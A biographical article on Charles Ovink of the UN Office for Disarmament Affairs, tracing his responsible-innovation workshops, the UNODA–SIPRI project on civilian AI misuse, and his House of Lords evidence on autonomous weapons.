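# Charles Ovink: career at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs

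## Education, earlier posts and the move into emerging technology

Charles Ovink is a political affairs officer at the United Nations (UN) Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports states' work on disarmament and arms control. He leads the office's work on responsible innovation in artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Charles Ovink*, a profile from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The institute is independent and has been UNODA's partner in a project on civilian AI.

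UNODA supports the meetings where states negotiate and vote on disarmament, but does not make policy itself. These include meetings of the First Committee (the UN General Assembly committee that deals with disarmament and international security) and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. UNODA's *Programmes Financed from Voluntary Contributions* (2020) lists other duties: publishing information on disarmament, encouraging governments to be open with each other about military matters, and helping countries to disarm former fighters after a war. In 2020, one branch dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, another dealt with all other weapons, including small arms, and a regional branch oversaw centres in Lomé, Lima and Kathmandu. Ovink worked at the Kathmandu centre, the UN Regional Centre for Peace and Disarmament in Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD), before he took up his present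 post.

Political affairs officers are the analysts and project managers of this system. In the United Nations' *Political Affairs Officer*, a vacancy notice for a post at UNRCPD, the officer reports to the centre's director and, "within delegated authority", gathers and analyses information, follows political developments, advises senior officials and maintains contacts with governments. The post also involves running a project on small arms and ammunition. Candidates normally need a master's degree in politics or a related subject and at least five years' experience. Experience in data analytics is desirable. An officer can draft a recommendation or teach a workshop but cannot commit a government to anything, so Ovink's advice to engineers is not binding.

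Most of that advice concerns civilian AI, meaning AI that people research, build or deploy for non-military purposes. Much civilian AI is dual-use, which means it has both peaceful uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, the home page of the project with SIPRI, mentions peaceful uses such as drones that deliver medical supplies or help UN peacekeepers monitor an area. It also lists political disinformation, cyberattacks, terrorism and military operations as possible forms of misuse, meaning deliberate, harmful use that the makers did not intend.

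An older arms control method is to stop dual-use goods at the border. UNODA's centre in Lima, for instance, trained customs officials from ten Caribbean states to prevent the spread of such items. Software is harder to stop this way because it doesn't have to be physically shipped. Responsible innovation addresses the problem earlier, by having the people who research and design a technology identify, weigh and reduce its possible harms as they work. That can only succeed if those people know the harms exist, and UNODA and SIPRI concluded from their early work together that people in civilian AI too often did not.

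### From Waseda to Kathmandu

Ovink came to emerging technology from politics. According to UNODA's biography of him on the project's home page, he has a master's degree from Waseda University in Tokyo, where he focused on political security and power transition (the study of what happens when a rising state catches up with a dominant one). No degree in engineering or computing appears in the biography. He was a consultant for the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching body, and for Creative Environmental Networks. He was also programme manager for UNU-WIDER, the university's institute for research on development economics, and then associate political affairs officer, the grade below his present one, at UNRCPD. The dates of the degree, the consultancies and the UNU-WIDER post are unknown, as is the date he joined UNRCPD, but by October 2019 UNODA listed him as a contact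 for the centre's workshops.

AI was a small part of what UNRCPD did. The centre supports disarmament measures that states in the region agree on and ask for, and it pays for its programmes entirely from voluntary contributions. In a report on the centre's year to June 2019, the United Nations (2019) described training in managing ammunition stockpiles, workshops on gun violence, and two regional meetings on a possible treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons.

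The one entry on AI covers AI/SUM, a large conference that the Japanese media company Nikkei organised in April 2019. The centre and UNODA's science and technology unit helped to arrange an on-stage conversation with Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The centre also moderated a panel on ethics and bias in AI, with speakers from the Canadian government, the Free University of Berlin and Microsoft. Ovink's biography lists the Nikkei AI Summit among his speaking engagements but gives no year. He may have moderated the panel, but the UN report does not name the moderator.

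### The RISE workshops

In 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published an Agenda for Disarmament, *Securing Our Common Future*. Its Action 28 is a commitment to "engage and work with scientists, engineers and industry to encourage responsible innovation". UNRCPD responded with sessions for science and engineering students, called Responsible Innovation Dialogues or Responsible Innovation for a Secure Environment (RISE), the name that lasted longer.

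UNODA told its donors that money or help in kind had come from the Japanese non-governmental organisation Rissho Kosei-kai, the software company SAP, a school of international studies in Singapore and the foundation of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In August 2019 the centre met governments, universities and technology companies in Singapore to strengthen its partnerships.

On 10 October 2019, in Bangkok, UNRCPD gave two scenario exercises to finalists of the ASEAN Data Science Explorers, an annual contest in which student teams from the ten countries then in ASEAN use data to address regional problems. In their own conclusions, which UNODA published, the finalists wanted innovators to consult a wide range of people, keep their products safe, legal and secure, and design them to prevent misuse as far as possible. They also expected people with different priorities and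 cultures to find it hard to agree on what counts as misuse, which makes it hard for designers to guard against it.

In Kathmandu, the centre worked with the Robotics Association of Nepal. On 6 November, probably also in 2019, the centre took the association's engineers through two scenarios, one on big data and one on computer vision (software that interprets images). UNODA presented the session as a direct response to Action 28.

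A second session followed on 4 February 2020 at Yantra 8.0, a technology festival with participants from Bangladesh, Bhutan, Indonesia and Nepal. Thirty-six young engineers and entrepreneurs worked through scenarios on computer vision and robotics and debated which risks should take priority. Moniral Islam, a competitor from Bangladesh, had come for a robot fight and found the workshop "a surprise", according to UNODA's *UNRCPD provides Responsible Innovation Workshop for machine learning and robotics engineers* (2020). Sabin Shrestha, from Nepal, said that the work had always been about "developing technologies and solving problems but never from a responsible side". The organiser chose which remarks to print, so the praise is weak evidence. The admission that these engineers had never discussed the subject is more useful, and is consistent with UNODA and SIPRI's conclusions about civilian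 AI.

RISE then moved online because of the pandemic. UNODA's *Students weigh security implications of emerging tech in new UN workshop series* (2020) announced the late-June launch with students from three universities in Singapore, the National University of Singapore, Nanyang Technological University and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. More than 30 of them joined four sessions from across Asia and the Pacific. They voted through a polling tool and mapped their opinions on online boards that everyone could write on at once. UNODA's *Youth discuss how to innovate responsibly and ‘secure our common future’* (2020) also describes debates on which technological and social problems deserve priority and what each choice would imply.

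### One exercise, step by step

UNODA gave the clearest description of its method after another session for the ASEAN Data Science Explorers, which took place online on 19 November 2020 with more than 20 finalists. As UNODA's *In Southeast Asia, data-science trailblazers train to innovate for the global good* (2020) tells it, the session went as follows:

1. The group discussed responsible innovation and "horizon scanning", the practice of looking ahead for developments that may cause trouble later, along with the possible effects of new technologies on disarmament.
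2. The students split into smaller groups and reviewed hypothetical scenarios. These involved criminal use, misinformation, algorithmic bias, copyright violations, the tasks that people give to autonomous systems, and responsibility for those systems' errors.
3. They asked who takes part in developing such a technology, what each person or organisation is responsible for, and what good or harm could follow at the national, regional and international level. They also asked who could deal with the harm, and how.
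4. They decided which problems to put first, considered what future developments might change their minds, and discussed why the groups had chosen differently.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a student team has written software to find flood victims in drone footage. The stakeholders include the team, the relief agency that flies the drones and the residents. One possible harm is that the software misses a victim, and the discussion group has to decide whether to hold the programmers or the agency responsible. Another is that an armed group uses the software to find people to attack. The team could restrict who receives the code, the agency could control access to the footage, and a government could regulate exports. One discussion group might rank the missed victim first because it is likely, while another might put the attack first because it is worse. Either ranking could change if any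 phone could run the software.

The students had more control in the 2021 round. Five teams met over four days of virtual workshops, which UNODA organised with the same three Singapore universities. Concerns the students had named in advance became the basis of a two-hour discussion with experts from seven organisations. These included Microsoft, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action).

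The participants then formed teams across disciplines and spent two days working out how technology could help solve security problems, with help from visiting specialists and UNODA mentors. In the last session they pitched their proposals to an expert panel, which discussed the implications of each and suggested improvements. UNODA's *Students pitch tech-based ideas for tackling peace and security challenges* (2021) praises the teams' creativity but describes none of the five proposals, so an outsider cannot judge how good they were.

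In September 2021 UNODA extended the format to people already working in industry. According to UNODA's *Young industry practitioners discuss how to innovate responsibly* (2021), forty young practitioners at the telecommunications company Vodafone joined two online workshops. They debated who is responsible when an autonomous system makes an error, how to deal with limited training data and biased algorithms, and what happens when someone puts a general-use technology to military use. UNODA's notices on RISE report what participants said and enjoyed, but not whether anyone later designed anything differently.

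### Ovink's part, and the turn to AI

UNODA named Ovink as a contact in each of these workshop notices. Until July 2020 he was listed with Jane E. Lawson, UNODA's peace and disarmament education coordinator for Asia and the Pacific, and from December 2020 he was the only contact. UNODA did not name the leader of any session in the notices, but in its biography of Ovink it credits him with leading responsible innovation work with all three Singapore universities and the ASEAN Foundation. These were RISE's partners, so he very probably led at least part of the programme.

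He was also promoted in this period. UNODA called him an associate political affairs officer on 7 December 2020 and a political affairs officer on 16 April 2021. The 2019 notice from Bangkok had already left out "associate", most likely by mistake. He still had the higher title in autumn 2025, according to UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025).

RISE dealt with emerging technology in general, but UNODA also ran a separate project with SIPRI, funded by the Republic of Korea, that dealt only with AI. Over the last week of April, probably in 2021 or 2022, young postgraduates who worked on AI met online with experts from New York University, Umeå University in Sweden, Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris and the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. The programme again included scenario exercises, along with a new and more practical task. On the final day, small groups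 used a model risk assessment tool to identify the risks of a given use of AI, find ways to reduce them and decide whom to involve outside the development team. UNODA added this task because, in its view, existing civilian efforts at responsible AI left out the risks to disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. Ovink was again the only contact.

The inference that RISE led Ovink to his later work on AI has a good deal of support. The AI workshops reused RISE's method, and his biography lists the Singapore universities alongside New York, Umeå and the Paris university, which had taken part in the Korean-funded week. Scholars from all four universities that supplied experts for that week also joined the advisory board of the larger EU-funded project that UNODA and SIPRI went on to run.

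## The UNODA and SIPRI project on civilian AI, 2023 to 2025

The EU-funded project Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security adopted the methods of RISE and the Korean-funded workshops, with a larger budget and a three-year plan. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, explained the reasons for the project in a 2022 proposal, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security*. The proposal's main concern was that civilian research would reach people who would use it to cause harm. The Islamic State group had already armed recreational drones in Syria, and propagandists could use image-generating AI to make deepfakes.

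AI is hard to control because software moves easily across borders, AI comes largely from private companies that want to protect their algorithms, and people with the skill to repurpose it live all over the world.

The diplomatic service repeated UNODA and SIPRI's conclusion that civilian developers were too often unaware of the risks, and added that some hesitated to join arms control discussions. It cited no survey of developers, so the size of the problem was unknown.

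### Money and division of work

On 18 November 2022, the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted Decision 2022/2269 under the EU's common foreign and security policy (CFSP). *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) sets a budget of €1,782,285.71 for the planned 36 months, or about €594,000 a year. UNODA may have spent less.

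Under the decision, UNODA carried out the project "supported by" SIPRI. The European Commission oversaw the money through an agreement with UNODA, and UNODA and SIPRI had to report jointly every three months to the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs. The Council stated that the project was not meant to create new standards, principles or regulation, and the partners could teach and persuade developers but had no power to require anything of them.

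The partnership looks more equal in practice than the wording suggests. UNODA lists only Ovink and Vincent Boulanin as project personnel. Boulanin, a political scientist, directs SIPRI's programme on the governance of AI and was lead author of a 2020 SIPRI report on responsible research and innovation in AI. He and Jules Palayer, from the same programme, led the project's 2025 workshop in New York and wrote its handbook and final report with Ovink.

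The project had an advisory board of six AI and robotics experts, which could advise on strategy and operations but not make final decisions. UNODA has not described what the board recommended. Some of its members' contributions are visible in the project's events:

- **Julia Stoyanovich** directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University (NYU). She spoke at the project's events in October 2024 and May 2025, and her centre co-hosted the second.
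- **Ludovic Righetti**, also at NYU, studies how robots plan and learn movements. He and Boulanin wrote an article on open research and dual-use risks in June 2025.
- **Frank Dignum** works on social simulations for policymaking at Umeå University, which helped to run the first student workshop.
- **Raja Chatila**, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne University, and **Edson Prestes**, of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, have both led ethics work at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The project's planners wanted to reach working engineers through this professional body.
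- **Abhishek Gupta** advised companies on responsible AI at Boston Consulting Group. He had also founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one of the organisations that met RISE students in 2021. He died before the project ended.

### The student workshops

The partners focused the plan on students because their earlier work had convinced them that any such effort had to include people still in training. They offered four two-day workshops to master's and doctoral students in AI, robotics and related subjects. The figures below come from UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), a running record of the project's activities.

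| Place | Dates | Local partner | Students | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmö | 16–17 November 2023 | Malmö and Umeå universities | 24 | 17 |
| Tallinn | 14–15 February 2024 | Tallinn University of Technology | 18 | 13 |
| Lisbon | 6–7 June 2024 | Instituto Superior Técnico | 18 | 11 |
| Brussels | 20–21 November 2024 | VUB AI Experience Centre | No figure found | No figure found |

The first three workshops reached 60 students. UNODA confirmed in its disarmament yearbook that the Brussels workshop took place, but does not seem to have published the attendance. Applicants for Brussels needed no background in ethics or security. The organisers paid for travel and accommodation, and chose students for their motivation and for diversity of region, gender, discipline and career plans.

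UNODA's *AI and international peace & security* (2025), a set of model slides for teachers, divides the course into three sessions. The first covers how AI can threaten peace, the second covers existing laws and voluntary rules, and in the third students assess risks themselves. The slides are from 2025, but they closely match the notes that Negishi, a participant, published after the Malmö workshop. Students there learned to distinguish misuse from accidents and from structural risks, which come from AI's wider effects on society. Negishi's examples were a deepfake of a politician, a recruiting system that makes biased decisions, and control of the AI market by a few corporations.

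The slides define risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. If a team scored each from 1 to 5, a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) would get the same score as an improbable disaster (1 × 5). The formula is useful for starting a discussion, but the students still have to decide which risk matters more.

In Tallinn and Lisbon, the students also did red-team and blue-team exercises. The terms come from cybersecurity, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. UNODA has not published the scenarios, but a hypothetical example can show how such an exercise fits the method in the slides.

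Suppose a student has written a program that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. The students first identify what could go wrong, and the red team suggests that someone could fake a president's voice during a border crisis. The students then decide whether they can tolerate the risk. They could accept it, reduce it, stop the work, or pass the problem to someone better able to handle it. UNODA considers acceptance unlikely where peace and security are at stake.

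The last step is to choose what to do. The blue team might add an inaudible marker to every recording (a "technical fix") or give the program only to known users (a "diffusion fix"). The red team could then look for ways to remove the marker or pose as a known user. If neither measure holds up, the student can consult colleagues or alert the university or the government.

The workshops were less international than planned. The European External Action Service had wanted each one to pair an EU university with a prominent one from another region, covering Latin America and the Caribbean, North America, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific. All four took place in the EU, and the only local partners UNODA named were European. Students from China and India attended each of the first three. Egypt is the only African country in UNODA's lists for those three workshops, although the Malmö list leaves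 out two of the 17 countries.

In October 2025 UNODA asked to extend the project, partly because participants from the Global South were finding it harder to get visas. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025) extended it to 31 March 2026 at no extra cost, so that UNODA could hold an activity in a region of the Global South.

### Experts and educators

Sixty students are a very small part of the AI workforce, so the partners also needed to reach people who could influence many more. On 13 and 14 September 2023, two months before the Malmö workshop, they brought together 15 experts from industry, universities, civil society and governance. The group discussed which trends in AI research could endanger peace and how responsible innovation could reduce the danger. A public event in May 2024 was about what AI developers could learn from biotechnology, a field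 with longer experience of dual-use research.

The partners also held meetings for teachers. In Lisbon, they held a roundtable on AI curricula the day before the student workshop. They did the same in Brussels, where professors and curriculum developers spent two hours comparing good practices and looking for gaps in teaching, according to FARI's *Responsible Innovation and the education of future AI practitioners* (2024), a notice from the conference that hosted the meeting.

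The largest effort of this kind took place in New York from 7 to 9 May 2025. It began with a tour of NYU's robotics centre and a panel on how the civilian AI community could help prevent misuse. SIPRI listed Stoyanovich, Boulanin, Peter Asaro of The New School and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University among the speakers. Over the next two days, researchers, educators and students discussed how to include dual-use risks in technical courses. They also met Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology; Adedeji Ebo, the deputy to the UN's disarmament chief; and Maritza Chan Valverde, who chaired the First Committee.

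Ovink made the same argument that July at AI for Good, an annual summit in Geneva organised by the International Telecommunication Union. Ovink, Palayer and Vivianne Manlai of the Talos Network argued before an audience of more than 200 that change has to start with the education of AI practitioners. In September Ovink joined a panel at a robot-learning conference in Seoul, in a session hosted by Google DeepMind and Seoul National University. The panel discussed large AI models that can control many kinds of robot, and the risks of their misuse. UNODA reported that he met researchers at Princeton University in October.

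### The First Committee side event

On 18 October 2024, the partners and the EU presented the project's subject to diplomats at an event alongside the First Committee's meetings. More than 60 people attended. Ovink moderated and asked the panel how civilian AI affects international peace and security, what current governance efforts do about it, and how to strengthen the connections between those efforts.

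Boulanin answered the first by describing accidents caused by design failures, political harm from misuse, and physical harm, including from AI in military robots. On governance, he pointed to two laws, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and California's AI Transparency Act. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, put more weight on the companies' willingness to act responsibly. He cited their work with the US government on safety principles, which he took as a sign that the industry accepted the need for regulatory limits.

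Kerstin Vignard, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, rejected the industry's usual argument that innovation is fragile or beneficial in itself. A government that thinks innovation is fragile has a reason to regulate lightly, but Vignard wanted strong regulatory standards to guide it. Stoyanovich questioned how far anyone could automate AI safety, and argued that people from different sectors first had to agree on the values that AI should serve.

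The panellists also had different priorities for connecting the technical and policy worlds. Stoyanovich emphasised education and held both developers and policymakers responsible for it. Meserole wanted AI developers and users to share an understanding of regulation. Vignard wanted to bring more technical experts into policy work, and said that many researchers did not know policymakers wanted their help.

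According to UNODA, all of them agreed that AI needs regulatory oversight. UNODA co-hosted the event and wrote the only detailed account of it, so there may have been more disagreement than the account shows. The account does not include Ovink's own answers to his questions.

### What the project achieved

UNODA and SIPRI delivered most of the activities they had promised. The plan allowed for up to nine expert dialogues, two of them public, and up to six private-sector roundtables. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) count seven thematic dialogues, two public panels and six closed-door roundtables with companies. They also list four roundtables with university staff and thank more than 200 experts. The project's blog also reached its planned length with its tenth post, Ovink's *Responsible Innovation in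 Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*.

The authors count five student workshops, one more than the four in UNODA's series. The fifth may be the New York meeting, since the original plan included a final international workshop for educators and selected students.

It is unknown whether the project changed what developers do. The European External Action Service had promised to use surveys before and after each activity to demonstrate the workshops' short- and long-term value, but no results appear to be public. The quarterly reports, which the Council was to use for its own evaluation, do not seem to be public either, and UNODA and SIPRI wrote them about their own work. The available evidence of success consists of activity counts and the organisers' descriptions.

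The final report uses the workshops as evidence of the original problem. Boulanin and colleagues found that students often lacked the vocabulary to connect their work with international security, and they called this evidence anecdotal. It supports the case for teaching the subject but does not show how much the students retained or used after the workshops.

A useful evaluation would survey former participants a year or more later on whether they had assessed the risks of a real project or changed how they released their work. It would also need a comparison group, because the organisers chose students partly for their motivation, and motivated students might have done these things anyway. Unsuccessful applicants would be a reasonable but imperfect choice.

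It is also hard to tell whether the project influenced universities. Boulanin and colleagues name four that have made some effort to teach ethics and responsible innovation widely: NYU, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn. All but Delft were partners in the project. The project may have encouraged those three, but UNODA and SIPRI may equally have chosen them because they were already interested.

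## Evidence to the House of Lords and published essays

The UK House of Lords transcript *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) contains many more of Ovink's own words than UNODA's accounts of its workshops and panels. On 30 March 2023 he answered questions from a committee of the Lords, Parliament's upper chamber, that was studying AI in weapons. Yasmin Afina, of the London think tank Chatham House, and Boulanin, Ovink's partner in the EU-funded project, testified with him. The three agreed on most points, but Ovink and Boulanin were colleagues, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between strangers would be.

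Ovink told the committee at the start that he represented UNODA and would therefore concentrate more on the dangers of military AI than on its benefits. UNODA includes the recording among the educational material on its page *Responsible AI and peace and security*.

### Speed, testing and universal rules

Ovink said that nobody had yet demonstrated what supporters of autonomous weapons often argue, that the weapons could hit targets more accurately and kill fewer civilians. This is compatible with Boulanin's answer, which listed greater precision only as a potential benefit that military planners usually cite. Ovink gave no figures on the accuracy of either humans or machines, and the lack of a demonstration does not rule out the benefit.

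Afina called speed the main advantage of military AI, especially for urgent decisions, including nuclear ones. Ovink accepted that faster analysis could help decision-makers, but he warned that leaders may feel they have to act sooner, with less time to discover a misunderstanding. His office worried about this most where nuclear-armed states were involved. It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for an action that involves AI, which increases the risk of unintended escalation. Ovink described how this could happen but cited no case in which it had. Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think, if they chose to use it that way.

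Engineers have to show that a weapon is reliable before anyone deploys it, but Ovink said it was unclear whether any proven method could do this for systems that adapt and are less predictable. The same test may give different results when repeated. Field conditions may differ from test conditions, and later changes to the data or algorithms can change how the weapon behaves.

Variation between runs is the easiest of these problems to deal with. If a weapon picks the right target in all of 1,000 independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, even if no two runs were identical. But the figure only holds for conditions like those of the trials. It doesn't cover a city that the engineers never simulated, or the same weapon after a software update.

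An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. Ovink mentioned that a few stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car misread it. In a note after the session, he added that people can design inputs that look normal to humans but cause a machine to make errors. When Lord Grocott pointed out that any weapon can fail, even a bayonet, Ovink replied that a bayonet fails in relatively few ways, which the person holding it can anticipate.

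Another of his notes was about training data. Armed forces have much smaller datasets than civilian developers, so an AI that learns from a country's past operations may pick up patterns that apply only to those conflicts.

Elon Musk and others had just called for a pause in AI development, and Lord Hamilton asked whether one was viable. Ovink described his answer as "almost an advertisement for the UN". He said any pause or regulation would have to be universal, because companies lead the research and almost anyone can acquire the results. Even if every state agreed, he said, that would not be enough without companies, universities and civil society. The rules would also have to restrict what armed groups could obtain.

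Afina pointed out that the most advanced AI needs computing power that only a few companies have. If so, a pause on that kind of AI could work with far fewer participants than Ovink required. His condition makes more sense for cheap civilian tools that an armed group could repurpose.

Ovink didn't think an AI arms race was inevitable, since states had stepped back from such races before. But he warned that a country's neighbours may see even a strictly civilian AI industry as a hidden military capacity.

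### The problem of definitions

Lord Grocott asked Ovink for a brief definition of an autonomous weapon system, but Ovink had no agreed definition to give. UNODA supports the group of governmental experts in which states discuss these weapons, and those states disagree about whether they need a definition. He reported some agreement that any description should avoid naming particular technologies and focus on what a weapon does and how far humans control it. He added that, as far as he knew, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works without defining a nuclear weapon.

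He also advised against a rigid national definition, which could later prevent a country from joining an international agreement. For example, a country whose law covered only weapons that keep learning during a mission would have to rewrite that law to join a later treaty covering every weapon that selects its own targets. This is a good argument for making a definition easy to change, but a weak one for having none. Boulanin used a working definition at SIPRI for legal and ethical analysis, and said that regulators might need a different one.

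### The exchange with Lord Houghton

The hardest questions came from Lord Houghton, a former head of the UK armed forces. When the Lords debated the committee's report a year later, he declared advisory roles with the companies Thales, Tadaweb and Whitespace as relevant interests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

Houghton said the committee had heard plenty about ethics and law and now needed to know how armed forces could comply with the law and still benefit from AI. He saw three ways to do this without new law. Governments could ban particular systems that were illegal or that even their developers could not understand. They could limit a weapon's autonomy so that a human was involved at some point. Or they could tighten the rules that already govern combat, such as rules of engagement. He asked the witnesses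 what "meaningful human control" would look like in practice.

Boulanin answered in the most detail. Designers can limit the types of target a weapon may attack, and commanders can let it search for ten minutes instead of three hours. Armed forces can put up fences or warn civilians to stay away, and they can keep a human supervisor who can intervene.

Ovink added that a weapon's surroundings matter. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, is relatively uncontroversial because there should be few civilians near it at sea. But nobody had shown that an algorithm could reliably make the judgments required by international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Speaking as a UN official, he relayed many states' argument that no weapon using AI to select and attack targets could make those judgments. He also relayed that the Secretary-General considered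 machines that kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and wanted international law to prohibit them.

Houghton objected that this seemed to rule out delegating anything to a fully autonomous system. He asked why anyone should prohibit such a system if people understood how it worked and constant evaluation had shown that the risk of it breaking humanitarian law was acceptable.

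Ovink first deferred to member states, which would decide on any prohibition. He then called Houghton's condition "a very big 'if'". He said that developers can test civilian AI in conditions very similar to those it will be used in, and asked what test could satisfy the committee that a weapon would behave in a war exactly as it had in the trial. He added that even if the system were completely explainable, a human would still have to be accountable for it.

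Houghton replied that it would be a human, the minister who had agreed to delegate the task to that machine in certain circumstances. Ovink accepted that the minister would be legally responsible. Houghton said that ministers already carry that responsibility whenever they authorise lethal force. Ovink then asked how accountable such a person could be for behaviour they did not understand and could not reasonably have been expected to foresee. Returning to the "very big 'if'", he said that someone would have to ensure that the minister or officer was properly informed, and that it was reasonable to hold them accountable if the weapon did something else. Houghton ended by saying that humans are sometimes probably as likely as machines to get it wrong.

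Houghton won the narrower argument, because Ovink gave no legal reason to ban a weapon that met the conditions and conceded that a minister could be legally responsible for it. Earlier, when discussing definitions, Ovink had said that states should prohibit weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all others. Houghton's hypothetical weapon would comply, so by that standard states would only have to regulate it. The Secretary-General's position would still require a ban, because it depends on human involvement and not on test results. Ovink did not say which approach should prevail, and as a UN official who defers to member states, he may not be free to choose.

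But Ovink was right that the argument depended mostly on its conditions. Houghton named no weapon that met them and no test that could prove one did. Ovink also distinguished legal responsibility from fair blame. A law can make a minister answer for anything a weapon does, but blaming the minister is fair only if they had a reasonable idea of what it might do, which signing an authorisation doesn't give them.

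Nobody answered Houghton's last remark, although it matters a great deal for any real decision. Settling it would require the error rates of soldiers and machines on the same task, which nobody at the session had. Afina took a position between the two. She thought that some human would always be accountable, and that human limitations could make it harder to obey the law in very fast situations.

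### Weapons reviews and advice to the UK

Ovink twice returned to Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons. Boulanin explained to the committee that the state must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. If the weapon passes, the reviewers will probably still recommend conditions for using it lawfully.

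Ovink encouraged states to share good practice in these reviews, especially to help other states, and said his office wanted to explore the subject further. He also asked what should happen when a state cannot satisfactorily assess whether a weapon complies. He left the question open, but he had already said that demonstrable reliability was essential before deployment, which suggests that a state in doubt should not deploy the weapon.

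Secrecy limits how much states will share. They have no legal duty to publish the results of a review, most do not, and Boulanin knew of no recent review of an autonomous weapon that he could report. States could still compare their methods, such as how many trials they require or when a software update requires a new review. Boulanin thought a weapon that kept learning would need a new review each time, since the learning might have made its effects unlawful.

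At the end of the session, Lord Fairfax asked each witness for one recommendation to the UK government. Boulanin wanted the UK to keep working in Geneva to clarify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Ovink's recommendation was mostly about civilian AI. He wanted the government to encourage responsibility throughout the life of an AI system, and to make peace and security part of developers' normal risk management. His project with SIPRI had the same aim. He had argued earlier that engineers often work on one small part of a system, so even junior staff can make choices with military consequences that they never see.

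He thought the UK was well placed to do this because its government had developed PRINCE2, a project management method that became standard practice in many places without international regulation. But a company that adopts PRINCE2 hopes to run its own projects better, whereas checks against misuse take time and mostly protect other people. Such checks may not spread as easily without some pressure from governments or customers.

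### The committee's report

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023, with 36 conclusions and recommendations. Whether the report used Ovink's evidence is unconfirmed. Its subjects overlap with his, especially human control, but many other contributors probably raised the same issues. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to the article *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones.

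The committee concluded that a working definition was possible, but the government resisted adopting one, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the April 2024 debate. The government's position was closer to Ovink's warning, though nothing suggests that he influenced it. The UN expert group that Ovink's office supports had produced no binding agreement on autonomous weapons by December 2025 (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025), and its status at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

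### Present misuse and hypothetical machines

Ovink could write more freely in an essay for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, some time after May 2023. The essay gives his UN post but includes a notice that the views are his own. He argues that public debate focuses too much on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people across most kinds of thinking, and too little on the misuse of existing AI.

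Ovink cited prominent warnings from 2023 as evidence. The open letter that Lord Hamilton had asked about called for a pause because AI was becoming "human-competitive" at general tasks. A one-sentence statement hosted by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, focused on AGI. Ovink thought AGI was some way off, and noted that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had once expected a machine with average human intelligence by 1978.

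The contrast is overstated in places. The one-sentence statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction, and one possible way is that a person misuses AI to make a weapon. Ovink's estimate of how far away AGI was also applied to the systems of 2023, which were much weaker than today's. His case for dealing with misuse doesn't depend on that estimate, because a tool can be dangerous when misused long before it matches a human at everything.

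His main example of misuse came from medicine. In 2022, researchers revealed that a drug-discovery model they had repurposed had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The researchers, Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, thought of the test while preparing a talk on how such software might be abused, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They publicised the result as a warning.

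The example shows how easily people can turn a peaceful tool to a harmful purpose, but the model produced only a list of molecules, not a weapon, and no one used it to hurt people. Ovink used the case mainly to compare life scientists with AI developers. Life scientists have long worked with arms control experts and recognise that others may misuse peaceful research. He thought that AI developers did not yet have the same awareness or contacts.

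Although Ovink signed the essay as an individual, much of it supports his official work. He describes the project with SIPRI and recommends working with industry, educators and students, as the project did. His reasons why AI is hard to control are the same ones the EU's diplomatic service gave in its 2022 proposal. The notice that the views are personal protects UNODA from responsibility for his wording, but he never clearly disagrees with the office in the essay.

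UNODA's biography of Ovink lists his writing for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* separately from what he wrote in his UN capacity, but gives no titles. He probably wrote or co-wrote *Civilian AI Is Already Being Misused by the Bad Guys*, though his authorship is unconfirmed. CommunityNews, a news account on the programmers' forum Devtalk, reposted the article's opening without an author or date. The opening tells the story of the 40,000 molecules in much the same words as Ovink's essay and draws the same lesson about "malicious actors". It places the researchers' announcement in "last March", so the article probably dates from 2022 or early 2023.

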